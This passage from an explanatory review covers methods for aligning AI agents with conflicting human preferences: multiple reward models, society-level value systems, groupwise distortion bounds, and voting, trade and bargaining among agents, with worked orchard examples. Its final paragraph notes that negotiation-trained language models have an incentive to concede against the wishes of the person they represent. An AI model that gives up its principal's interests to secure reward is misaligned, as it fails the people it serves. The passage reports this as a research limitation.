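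The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with 30 scripted users, who each labelled 50 or 100 clips. They measured the users' mean utility, the mean utility of the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does. With accurate labels, three or five reward models did better on all three measures than either one model for everyone or a separate model for each user. The single model combined conflicting preferences, and the individual models had too little data. The advantage largely remained when they changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

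People may also agree on what a value means but disagree about its importance. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) call the weights a person gives to different values their value system. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learn one reward per value for the whole society and a separate set of weights for each group. If a firefighter's action scores 0.2 for professionalism and 0.8 for saving lives at any cost, its combined reward is 0.38 in a group that weights these values at 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.62 in a group with the weights reversed.

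In a simulated fire with 15 agents, the groups' value systems ranked 96.8% of pairs as their members did, compared with 92.2% for an earlier method. In a driving task with 28 agents, they matched on 90.8% of pairs, compared with 89.0% for the earlier method. The agents were simulated and shared the same definition of each value. The method also requires agents to judge behaviour by each value separately, which takes more labels than asking which behaviour they prefer overall.

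*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that asymptotically achieves Gölz and colleagues' distortion bound within every group at once, even if the groups overlap. The algorithm learns one policy whose output depends on the groups a person belongs to. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone received the same lottery.

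The algorithm can serve a different coffee to each group, and PREC can give each user's robot a suitable policy, whereas five agents in one orchard produce a single outcome for everyone. Learning several rewards for the orchard shows where people disagree, but someone still has to choose between those rewards.

Halpern and colleagues suggest taking turns by sampling from several learned policies, so that behaviour over time reflects the range of views. In the 55/45 example, the agents could carry out the majority's favourite plan in 55% of episodes and the minority's in 45%. They would need a shared random signal, because five agents drawing separately would all choose the same plan in only 7% of episodes. Taking turns also doesn't suit irreversible choices such as cutting down the trees, because the other group would have no orchard when its turn came.

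### Combining objectives before or after the agents act

All of the methods so far could supply MARP with a reward before its agents start to learn. Alternatively, each agent could pursue one person's objective, and the agents could vote, bargain or trade to decide what to do.

Combining people's objectives first makes coordination easier. All agents can then receive the same payoff, so none gains by stripping the orchard at the others' expense. But a single reward doesn't show who disagreed or why. If the designer later decides that it neglects a minority, the agents can't correct it by negotiating, because none of them represents that minority.

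Keeping the objectives separate preserves this information, but the agents may not use it well. Suppose harvesting a patch early is worth 1 each to two people and −5 to a third. If their agents vote, they harvest early and the group loses 3 in total, because the vote doesn't measure how strongly each person feels. Pooled comparisons also leave this out, and would lead to the same mistake because two of the three labels favour an early harvest.

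Trade can take strength of preference into account. The third person's agent could pay one of the others 1.5 to vote for waiting. Compared with an early harvest, the third person would then be 3.5 better off, the person paid would be 0.5 better off, and the remaining person would lose 1, for a total gain of 3. This only works if the third person has something to offer, so a poor person with the same objection would be outvoted.

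Bargaining gives more to people who can manage without an agreement. A standard model, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of each person's gain over having no deal. If all three people in the table of harvest plans would get 0 without a deal, they choose Y, worth 8, 5 and 3. If the first person could get 7 alone, the gains are 5, 6 and 1 from X, a product of 30, and 1, 5 and 3 from Y, a product of 15. They therefore choose X, and the third person's value drops from 3 to 1, although neither the plans nor anyone's preferences have changed. An owner whose robot can strip the orchard faster than the others' robots has this kind of advantage.

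Separate objectives also bring back the social dilemma. After the agents agree to spare a patch, each may gain by eating from it anyway, so they need binding contracts or a planner to enforce the deal. They could also damage the orchard while they are still negotiating.

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches to train language models. Two copies of a model received opposing aims, such as protecting a patient's confidentiality and freeing an innocent prisoner, and had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. Another language model scored the plan on a single collective objective, and failing to agree earned zero. Only one copy learned from each conversation.

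In new conflicts, a language-model judge preferred the negotiating model's solutions to those of a model trained alone on the same objective in 68% to 73% of the comparisons with a consistent verdict. On open-ended questions without a conflict, the negotiating model won only 38% to 40% of the time on the collective objective. The researchers didn't measure how well the solutions served each side's aim. They note that quick agreement may mean premature compromise. Failing to agree earns zero reward, so a model has an incentive to concede even when the person it represents would prefer no deal.
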